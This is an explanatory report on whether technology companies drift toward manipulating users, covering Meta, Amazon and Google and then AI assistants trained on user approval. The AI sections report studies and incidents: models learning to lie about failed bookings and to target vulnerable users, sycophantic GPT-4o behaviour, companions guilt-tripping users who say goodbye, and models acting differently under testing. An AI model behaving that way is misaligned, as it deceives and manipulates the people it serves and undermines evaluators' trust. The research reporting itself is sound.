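Only a parent can lift the daily limit or the night-time block, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Meta must also silence notifications to teenagers at night and during school hours, ban the cosmetic surgery filters and offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalised. PPC Land (2026) reports that the judge signed the agreement the day the parties filed it and that Meta has six months to change its products.

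Meta's settlement doesn't change infinite scroll, as a Stanford researcher points out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). An independent auditor will have access to Meta's internal data, but Meta doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, and the public probably won't see the auditor's reports. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

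The terms about rivals fit the competition view, since Meta agreed to the tighter limits only if its main competitors face them too, and agreed to pay $5 billion more if they do. But a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals might have asked for the same terms. The law professor James Grimmelmann told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta is trying to move the whole industry to strict age checks and controls.

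Jury selection began on 28 October in a second Los Angeles trial, over the claims of two more teenagers. Meta had settled with one of them days earlier and settled with the other on 30 October, leaving Snap as the only company still expected to face the jury, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Also in October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about their privacy. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that the judge called the deception intentional and that Meta expects to win on appeal. That case concerned what Meta told people about their data rather than designs that keep them scrolling.

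Unless a higher court overturns it, the verdict in Kaley's case establishes that two companies' negligence contributed substantially to one person's illness. Negligence doesn't require an intention to manipulate anyone. The jury also didn't have to decide whether the companies treated users worse in 2020 than in 2012, which we would need to know to judge drift.

A settlement is weaker evidence of misconduct than a verdict, because a company may settle a case it expects to win. *Meta Stares Down Trillion-Dollar Threat as Landmark Social Media Trial Begins* (Mekelburg, 2026) reports that before the Oakland trial, a lawyer for California put the possible penalties at about $193 billion. A company that thought it had only a one in ten chance of losing that much would save money, on average, by paying $17 billion to settle.

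### Amazon: joining and leaving Prime

Amazon launched Prime, its paid membership for fast delivery and other benefits, in 2005. Jeff Bezos told shareholders in 2018 that it had passed 100 million members, and in 2021 that it had passed 200 million. In June 2023, the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that it had signed people up without their consent and then made it hard for them to cancel.

According to the FTC, Amazon showed shoppers prominent buttons at checkout that enrolled them in Prime, while the option to buy without joining was harder to find. To cancel, members had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon introduced this process in 2016, and staff called it Iliad, after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. Business Insider, citing internal documents, reported in 2022 that cancellations had fallen by 14% at one point in 2017, after the process began.

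Staff knew about the problem. One internal comment that the FTC published called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer", and another described the business of driving subscriptions as "a bit of a shady world". The FTC alleged that Prime's managers slowed or rejected changes to simplify cancelling because the changes would have cost the company money.

In July 2022, after complaints from consumer groups and talks with the European Commission, Amazon let Prime members in the EU cancel in two clicks. It didn't make cancelling easier for American members until April 2023, shortly before the FTC sued. Amazon had the same product and much the same power over its customers in both places, so the difference in timing suggests that regulators made it change.

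The case went to trial in September 2025, shortly after the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking people's billing details before showing them Prime's terms. Amazon settled within days for $2.5 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. Of that, $1.5 billion was for refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. Amazon must now show a clear button for declining Prime and provide an easy way to cancel.

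Of the three histories, Amazon's is the closest to what the drift claim predicts, because Amazon added the obstacles to cancelling when Prime was already large and kept them as Prime grew. But the FTC's case was about the later years, so it provides little evidence of how easy it was to cancel before 2016. We also don't know what share of members stayed because of the obstacles in any given year. Iliad, like other subscription traps, didn't change what people wanted.

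### Google: the shrinking label

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, saw the danger in advance. In a 1998 paper on their search engine, they wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Google began selling search advertisements two years later. The metric that matters here is clicks on them, because advertisers mostly pay per click. Since then, it has repeatedly changed how it marks them:

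| When | How Google marked advertisements above the results |
|---|---|
| Until 2013 | A coloured background behind the advertisements |
| From late 2013 | A white background, with a small yellow "Ad" label beside each one |
| 2016 | A green label, the same colour as the web addresses |
| 2017 | A green outline instead of a solid label |
| 2019 on phones, January 2020 on computers | A black "Ad", where ordinary results had the website's icon |
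| 2022 | The word "Sponsored" in bold, on its own line |
| 2025 | One larger heading for the whole group, and a button to hide them |

In an experiment published in 2012, Benjamin Edelman and Duncan Gilchrist randomly varied the labels that people saw on search advertisements. People who saw "Paid Advertisement" clicked on about a quarter fewer advertisements than people who saw "Sponsored link" or "Ad". The effect was strongest for people with little education or online experience. In June 2013, the FTC told search companies in a letter that their advertisements had become harder to tell from ordinary results. A few months later, Google dropped the coloured background behind its search advertisements.

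Google's influence grew over these years, from about 80% of US searches in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020, according to the 2024 ruling in which a federal judge found that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. Up to January 2020, the history looks like drift. However, users and journalists complained so much about the January 2020 design that Google removed the icons on computers within two weeks, and the labels have since become easier to see although Google remains dominant. By 2022 it was also defending itself against the government's monopoly case, so it had reasons to be careful.

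Emails from that case show that in early 2019, when advertising revenue was falling short of its target, advertising staff pressed the search team to increase the number of searches. Ben Gomes, who ran search, warned that it would be easy to do this in ways that were bad for users, such as turning off spelling correction, and worried that his team was getting "too close to the money". The emails don't concern the labels, and they aren't evidence that Google made search worse on purpose.

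We can't tell from screenshots how many people mistook an ad for an ordinary result under each design. Google said in 2016 that the green label had received good feedback from users and advertisers. Finding out whether its labels became more deceptive would require showing the old designs to comparable groups of people and counting their mistakes.

### Doctorow's account of decay

The best-known explanation of why platforms get worse comes from the writer Cory Doctorow. In a 2023 essay on TikTok, he argued that a platform is good to its users at first. Once they can't easily leave, it mistreats them to please business customers, such as advertisers and sellers. Once those customers depend on it too, it mistreats them as well, keeps the gains for itself, and then dies. Doctorow calls this "enshittification", also the title of his 2025 book.

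Facebook is one of his main examples. People joined because their friends were there, and the feed showed them what those friends posted. Once so many friends had joined that it was hard for any of them to leave, Facebook filled the feed with advertisements and publishers' articles. Later it showed publishers' posts to fewer of their followers unless the publishers paid. Users stayed because their friends did, which is the trap Bursztyn and colleagues measured among students.

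Doctorow argues that the people in charge of technology companies would always have taken more if they could, but that rivals, regulators, users' own tools (such as ad blockers) and hard-to-replace staff with scruples used to stop them. These restraints weakened as companies bought their rivals and grew powerful enough to influence regulators. Unlike the competition view, this argument gives a reason why conduct would get worse as a company gains influence.

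But much of the decay he describes isn't manipulation. Doubling the advertisements in a feed makes it worse for viewers but doesn't bypass their judgment. Young platforms aren't always good to their users, either. Between 2011 and 2014, when LinkedIn was much smaller, it repeatedly sent invitations to users' contacts in the users' names, and in 2015 it agreed to pay $13 million to settle a lawsuit over this. Amazon's hard-to-cancel membership helped create the lock-in rather than following from it.

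The last stage has also been slow to arrive. Schuettler reports that Meta took in more than $200 billion last year and has a market value of $1.8 trillion. Doctorow could reply that decline takes time, but his prediction is hard to test without a date. The earlier stages are easier to test. If he is right, a platform should treat users worse after leaving becomes difficult, and better if a law or a new tool makes leaving easy again.

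### Studies that follow many companies

Three histories can't show a tendency across an industry. To show one, researchers would have to follow a large sample of companies for years and record their designs at regular intervals, and very few studies have come close to doing this.

Most studies of dark patterns look at a single point in time. In 2019, Arunesh Mathur and colleagues used software to search about 11,000 shopping websites and found dark patterns on roughly 11% of them. More popular sites were more likely to have them. We would expect this if companies got worse as they grew, but the dark patterns might instead have helped those sites become popular, or popular sites may just have more features of every kind, including bad ones.

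In 2024, consumer protection authorities from several countries examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions, and found a possible dark pattern on 76%. The gap between this and the 11% that Mathur's software found among ordinary shops is almost no evidence of a trend, because subscription sellers have more to gain from such tricks, and human inspectors notice things the software would have missed.

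Maximilian Hils, Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme tracked websites over time and found that the number using cookie consent pop-ups from specialist companies doubled between June 2018 and June 2019, then doubled again in the following year. This growth came as new privacy laws took effect. They counted pop-ups whether or not they were manipulative, and many may have been fair. The study shows that a design can spread quickly across the web when companies have a reason to adopt it, but not that larger companies adopt worse versions.

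Public archives of old web pages would help only partly. They can preserve a shop's front page from 2012, but they rarely have pages behind a login, such as those for cancelling a subscription, and they can't reproduce a user's personalized feed.

### Companies that held back

Some companies have given up engagement or income. In early 2018, Facebook told investors that showing fewer viral videos had cut the time people spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%. That was a real sacrifice for a company that depends on advertising, though it came after a year of severe criticism over false news and the 2016 election. The same overhaul also encouraged a worse kind of engagement, probably unintentionally. Facebook began to favour posts that drew comments and shares, and the *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Facebook's own researchers had found this rewarded outrage.

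Publicly announced limits don't always restrain the company that adopts them. In 2023, TikTok announced a default daily limit of 60 minutes for users under 18, though teenagers could enter a passcode to keep going. Internal documents from a lawsuit by Kentucky, reported by NPR in 2024, show that in tests the tool cut teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok measured the tool's success partly by whether it improved public trust through press coverage.

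Netflix is a better counterexample. In May 2020, it said it would ask customers who had watched nothing for a year or more whether they still wanted to pay, and would cancel their subscriptions if they didn't answer. No regulator had demanded this, and it meant giving up some income. But Netflix also said that such accounts were less than half of one percent of the total, so it gained some goodwill for little lost income.

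In most of the clearest cases in which a company changed course, public criticism or legal pressure came before the change or within days of the mistake. One example is OpenAI's withdrawal in 2025 of a model update that flattered users. These cases are evidence that companies can be stopped, but weaker evidence that they stop themselves. Voluntary restraint is hard to see from outside, though, because a company that tests a manipulative feature and decides not to release it has no reason to announce it.

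### What lawsuits leave out

Court records are the best source on what companies knew, but they are a poor sample of how companies behave. Suppose that 10 of 100 large companies and 10 of 100 small ones trick their customers. Regulators sue eight of the large offenders, which affect more people and can pay larger penalties, and one of the small ones. Someone who relied on court records might conclude that growth corrupts companies, even though large and small companies were equally likely to trick their customers.

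Older and larger companies also accumulate more internal records. Meta could produce a 2019 presentation on teenagers' well-being because by then it employed people to study the subject. A company that never studied whether it was harming anyone would have fewer documents suggesting harm. If courts and journalists treat every memo that raises a concern as proof of guilt, companies may stop doing the research, and outsiders would then know even less.

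The employees' remarks in the June 2026 order are genuine, but they aren't a balanced sample of what Meta's staff thought. The lawyers on each side chose which documents to show. Because Meta had asked the judge in Oakland to decide the case without a trial, the judge also had to read the evidence in the way that favoured the other side.

Settlements can also hide bad conduct, because much of the evidence may never become public if a company settles before trial. Claims Journal reports that after Kaley's trial, the next two teenagers whose cases were due for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies. So the cases we know most about may be the ones in which the two sides couldn't agree on a settlement, and these aren't necessarily the ones with the worst conduct.

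American law also steers these cases away from the influence that matters most to the drift claim. Companies have broad protection from liability for what other people post, so plaintiffs concentrate on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. In the Oakland case, the judge limited the states' unfair-design claims to filters that alter people's appearance, tools for limiting time and Instagram's multiple accounts. The jury would not have had to decide whether the recommender had changed what teenagers wanted.

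## Whether AI assistants trained on users' approval learn to manipulate

The video app can influence users through what it shows and where its switches are. An AI assistant can also reply to them. If a user says she is spending too much time on it, it can agree, reassure her or change the subject. The same assistant may help with her work and advise her about a quarrel on the same day. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of these people had used general assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used an app designed for companionship.

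One update to an AI assistant can change all its conversations at once, whereas a human adviser who starts flattering people can mislead only their own clients. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by late 2025, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

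### Why an AI company might hold back

AI companies also have some reasons to manipulate people less than social networks do. Many sell to businesses, and a firm that buys an assistant for its accountants wants the accounts done correctly and quickly. The AI company also pays for the computing power used in each answer, so it may lose money on a heavy user who pays a flat fee. Assistants might therefore flatter less when their makers earn most of their income from businesses, but there is little evidence on whether they do.

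Outsiders can scrutinise a chatbot more easily than a feed, because anyone can ask a chatbot a question and publish the answer, while a personalised feed is visible only to its user. The company can also test a new model on thousands of invented conversations before releasing it. But Bengio and colleagues report that such testing has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when tested. The company also has to think of testing for manipulation.

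### How training can reward manipulation

A language model first learns to predict text, and its maker then trains it to give better answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the second stage. The model writes answers to a prompt, several signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it.

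A thumbs-up records how a user felt about an answer when they read it. More useful answers get more thumbs-ups, but so do answers that praise the user or conceal a mistake the user can't check. Training on these ratings reinforces whatever raised them, including manipulation. The mildest result is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what pleases them even when it is wrong or bad for them.

Other signals can keep this in check, depending on how much they count. In an invented example, a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model could reply honestly or flatter the user:

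| Answer | Score for quality | Score for user approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

Once users' approval counts for more than a third of the total score in training, an assistant scores higher by flattering them. An engineer who raised the weight on approval from 20% to 40% would cross that threshold, though they might only have wanted to listen to users more.

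Rewarding continued use can have a similar effect. A model that scores higher whenever the user sends another message may learn to make it awkward to say goodbye. Even without such training, a company that releases whichever version brings the most people back selects for the same thing, as the outer loop does in Krueger's simulations.

### Models that learned whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a model learns from users' ratings. The researchers started with a small model from Meta that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, had the new version talk to more simulated users, and repeated this several times.

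In one setting, simulated users asked the model to book things such as flights, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when they heard about it. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to discourage them from travelling, with remarks such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

In another setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft. When all users rewarded encouragement to give in, the model learned to encourage them. The researchers then had only 2% of users reward it. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, and encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

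Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 20 reward encouragement and 980 reward good advice. An assistant that gives everyone good advice pleases 980 people, but it can please all 1,000 by encouraging the 20 instead. The company would see approval rise from 98% to 100%, which looks like a modest improvement.

The usual safeguards worked poorly. The model remained harmful even when standard safety training made up three quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, after this filtering the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead discouraged people from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training, and they showed none when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

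The main weakness of the experiments is that the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. The experiments show what training does if some people reward bad advice, but not how many people do. In one setting, which Williams and colleagues themselves call unrealistic, users who took up a harmful habit then rated the chatbot more highly. They found similar behaviour in larger models made by Google, but all the models they trained were far weaker than today's. They also cite a study with real people, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about whether answers were correct.

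None of this required the model to plan far ahead. When the researchers rewarded it over as many as ten steps, harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two, although training was unstable over the longer periods. So unlike the recommenders in Russell's argument, a model that learns from ratings can do harm just by seeking immediate approval.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Among other changes, it added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later wrote that each change had looked beneficial, but that together they had weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Much the same shift occurs in the invented example.

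The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing four employees, that people were also more likely to come back daily to this version, known internally as HH, a detail missing from OpenAI's account. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

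The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH prolonged conversations and praised users too readily. OpenAI says it had to choose between these subjective impressions and positive results from tests and users, and it chose to launch.

The new version reached all users on Friday 25 April. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained at once. When one mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

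OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a launch.

The reversal was partial. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the version OpenAI restored was one of them. It remained the default until August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, a less flattering model. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI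 retired GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, but some of them protested.

The episode is good evidence that companies can arrive at manipulative designs by trial and error. It also shows how a company can select a model because users return to it daily, without having trained it to bring them back. The comparison between A/B tests and Krueger's simulations had left this uncertain. But OpenAI's staff had warned about the flattery before the launch, so if recklessness is enough for manipulation, as Marcia Baron thinks, OpenAI's managers may be partly to blame.

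Users forced a correction within days, as people who trust customers to protect themselves would expect. However, the flattery was crude enough to be funny, and a subtler version might have gone uncorrected. The people in the A/B test had seen the same behaviour and mostly liked it, perhaps because each saw only a few pleasant answers.

We know less about how much harm the flattering versions did. The *New York Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With so many users, some would be ill whatever ChatGPT wrote, so we can't tell from these figures how many it made ill.

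### What flattery does to people's judgment

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the best evidence on ordinary users. On questions asking for personal advice, 11 leading models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do about 48% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

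In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an AI model, which either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. After eight rounds, people whose model took their side rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated their model higher for quality and trust, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

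A company that trained a model on those ratings would therefore make it flatter users more. The effects were about as strong when the model wrote in a neutral tone as in a warm one. In a related experiment with imagined disputes, telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence on them. So laws that require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human may do little about this problem.

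The experiments had no neutral model for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people reacting to criticism rather than to flattery. Although the paper's title mentions dependence, the researchers only asked people after one conversation whether they would return, and didn't measure whether they did.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 participants each talked briefly to three unlabelled AI systems, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. But almost half preferred one of the other two, so a company could keep many customers with a more honest assistant. In a longer experiment in the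 same paper, people who used sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used a neutral system. The users of sycophantic AI felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives.

### Companions that resist goodbyes

Companion apps have more reason than a work assistant to prolong a conversation. In De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, the researchers examined what six popular apps do when someone says goodbye. They had a language model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the companion, and then announce that it was leaving. They did this 200 times for each app and counted the replies that pressed the user to stay:

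| App | Share of replies to a goodbye that were manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, others that the companion would suffer, and some described physically holding the user back. Flourish, a public benefit corporation that markets itself as a wellness app, produced no such replies, so a companion doesn't have to behave this way. The audit doesn't show why the other five did. Their makers might have intended it, or the models might have learned it from users' reactions. The models might also have been imitating clingy characters from fiction, especially on apps where users write the characters.

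To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Those randomly assigned a polite farewell stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other manipulative replies kept people for between 42 and 63 seconds.

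The researchers found that people stayed out of curiosity after the "one more thing" message, and that anger made them write more in response to all the manipulative replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. In a sample of conversations that continued, three quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave. This fits the working definition of manipulation well, but it covers only a minute or so of one conversation with an unfamiliar companion, and it isn't evidence that anyone came to want the companion more.

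In a further experiment, these tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, particularly when the companion sounded needy or controlling. That gives companies a reason to avoid the worst messages. But the "one more thing" message held people longest and drew the fewest negative reactions, so a company that tested its farewells on both engagement and complaints would probably keep it.

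For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been romantically involved with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Most also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and sometimes pushed unwanted sexual content. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers found some participants by contacting people who had posted about their experiences online, so we can't tell how common this behavior is.

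Some people do stop using chatbots, however. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. About a quarter of those 439 no longer used chatbots at all. The study also linked sustained companionship with chatbots to lower well-being, apparently because users had less human contact. But it didn't assign anyone to use a companion, and people may have turned to one because their friendships were failing.

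### Wanting a companion without liking it

Psychologists distinguish liking something, which means enjoying it, from wanting it, which means feeling driven to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a person with an addiction may want something more and more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues tested whether AI companionship can have this effect.

The researchers adjusted the internal workings of an AI model to create versions that were more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user as a friend would, while the coldest was formal and distant. The 2,028 British adults in the study were randomly assigned to different versions and talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

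| Measure, out of 100 | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found the first conversation | 11 points higher |
| How engaging they found the twentieth | 4 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| How helpful they found the model | No measurable difference |

People got used to the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. They also became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. Over the month, 23% of participants became sadder about stopping while liking the model less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person develops this pattern.

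This is some of the closest evidence we have of an AI system changing what people want. When people in a separate trial talked to the model only once, warmth had no measurable effect on their wish for AI companionship a month later, so repeated use seems to matter. But the researchers mostly asked people about their feelings and intentions, and didn't check whether they looked for a companion after the study ended. The sadness also rose mainly in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose access, and feeling a little sad then isn't a sign of addiction.

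Four weeks with a warm version neither improved nor worsened people's emotional or social health compared with a cold one, so people who liked talking to it may have lost only time. An earlier study by OpenAI and MIT, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month and found that a humanlike voice made no difference. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, but this may be because unhappy people use ChatGPT more.

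Moderately warm versions were the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the warmest put people off. The researchers also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that warmth had risen over that period, but the typical 2025 model was still somewhat less warm than people found most engaging. A company that used ratings to set its model's warmth would therefore still have a reason to increase it.

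Measuring satisfaction over a longer period, as OpenAI promised to do, could help. In this trial, first-day ratings exaggerated how much people would like a warm model after a month, so a company that waited would see less reason to build one. But if the company measured how many people came back, it might reward a model that people still wanted to use even though they liked it less.

### Whether knowing the user makes it worse

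An assistant that remembers its users could in principle learn each person's weak points. So far, experiments have found little sign of this. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI model on five consecutive days. One group's model had access to their earlier conversations, another's had a profile of each person based on a long questionnaire, and the third's had no information about them.

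Personalisation didn't make people feel closer to the model or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. After the first session, people with personalised models were less inclined to take the advice, perhaps because it seemed presumptuous. A few differences went the other way. For instance, people whose model remembered them gradually disclosed more about themselves, although they didn't report doing so. Kirk and colleagues also found that giving their model a memory mostly had no effect.

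Repeated use had clearer effects. In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the model, thought it more competent and became more willing to follow its advice. In every group except the one whose model had a questionnaire profile, they also became less comfortable asking other people for advice. Every participant used some version of the chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of using AI from that of spending five days thinking about one's relationships.

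These null results don't contradict Williams and colleagues. The models in both trials had information about each person but hadn't learned from that person's reactions, which is how the simulated therapist learned whom to encourage. Some researchers want companies to train assistants on each user's reactions. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on average ratings produces a model that suits nobody. If 60% of people prefer blunt answers and 40% want careful qualifications, the model serves the minority badly. Gârbacea proposes that assistants learn continuously from each user's ratings and engagement, and considers the risk of manipulation manageable if every version has to obey the same safety limits.

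The complaint about averages is fair, but in experiments by Williams and colleagues, adding general safety training did little to stop a model that had learned which users it could exploit. Williams and colleagues expect training models for individual users to make the problem worse. Limiting topics such as drugs also wouldn't stop a model that had learned that one person can't resist being told she is misunderstood.

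### The companies' written rules

Unlike most social networks, the leading AI companies publish detailed rules for how their products should treat people. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to flatter users sycophantically or steer them through psychological manipulation. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, rules out flattery, optimising for engagement and exploiting psychological weaknesses. It allows Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because it does them good. It also treats any influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, which resembles the first condition of the two-part test described earlier.

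OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it released the April update. Fortune pointed out at the time that the model's new personality directly conflicted with that rule. The company hadn't built a test for sycophancy, but it did measure whether people came back.

The October rules and the memo about daily users date from the same month. They don't strictly conflict, since a useful assistant also attracts more people. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and says that when people return to ChatGPT, it shows that the product is useful. But although the Model Spec governs what a model should write, a target for daily users can influence which model the company releases. If a slightly more flattering version brings more people back, staff need a way to find out why before they count it as a success.

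Anthropic's rules are harder to compare with its practice, because the public knows much less about its internal decisions than about OpenAI's. Cheng and colleagues found 11 models too ready to take users' side, including models from both companies, but they ran the tests before Anthropic published its constitution. To judge either company's rules, outsiders would need to know which measures it uses to decide whether to release a new model, and how often it has rejected a version that users liked.

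### Politics and the regulation of AI

Nearly all this research is about how people use AI or treat those around them, and much less is about whether assistants change what people want from politics. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model trained on users' approval learned to agree with their political opinions, however extreme. That might strengthen the opinions people already have, but it wouldn't push everyone in the direction a company preferred.

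A company could instead instruct its assistant to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues cite research by Hackenburg and colleagues on AI systems set up to change people's minds about political issues. Tailoring arguments to each person had a small effect compared with the choice of model, its training and the strategy it used. So an assistant might not need to know much about its users to influence their politics.

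AI companies have a direct interest in what voters want from AI regulation, and ordinary use of an assistant could influence that. Kirk and colleagues found that after a month with a warm version of an assistant, people believed somewhat more strongly that AI systems are really conscious, by about 5 points out of 100, although most still doubted it. They were also more likely to see the AI as a friend than a tool. Someone who thinks of an assistant as a conscious friend might oppose a law that would shut it down, or might support stricter rules on how companies treat it. The researchers didn't ask participants about such laws or rules. There seems to be almost no research on whether months of using an assistant change people's views on how governments should regulate the company that makes it.

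## Whether advertising turns an AI assistant's advice into manipulation

A company that sells advertising in its AI assistant gains a new reason to influence users, because advertisers will pay to affect what they choose. Almost every definition of manipulation covers an adviser who is paid to recommend a product while appearing neutral. A labelled advertisement in a box below the advice is different, since users can see what it is and ignore it. Whether advertising makes the advice manipulative therefore depends largely on whether companies keep the two separate.

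### How advertising came to ChatGPT

Assistants are expensive to run, and most users don't pay. About 95% of ChatGPT's users are on its free plan or its cheapest paid plan, Go, according to Advisorpedia's *The Last Ad-Free Frontier Is Gone*. OpenAI says advertising helps pay for the infrastructure behind these two plans.

In 2024, Sam Altman told an audience at Harvard Business School that advertising was a "last resort" and that combining it with AI felt "uniquely unsettling" (Primer). Late that year, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was considering what an advertising model might look like but had "no active plans" for one. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI launched its Go plan in the United States at $8 a month and announced that Go and the free plan would carry advertisements (Willison, 2026). It began testing them on 9 February. By June, the test had spread to Britain,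 Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and businesses could buy advertisements through a self-service system (Robinson, 2026, *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*).

OpenAI promises that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and it labels the advertisements and keeps them visually separate from the answers. It picks them by matching advertisers' submissions to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the advertisements the user has responded to. Advertisers see only totals, such as views and clicks. Users can turn off personalisation, and people on the free plan can refuse advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users* reports that, at launch, OpenAI showed no advertisements to users under 18 and kept advertisements away from sensitive topics such as health and politics.

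Advertisements are now fairly common in AI assistants. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reports that they appeared on 26% of about 50,000 queries related to buying something, compared with 29% in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Robinson found them on about 13% of more than 400,000 responses across a broader mix of topics. *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, September 2026) reported that they were becoming more common in retail conversations among US desktop users. These counts come from different questions and users, so comparing them doesn't reveal a trend.

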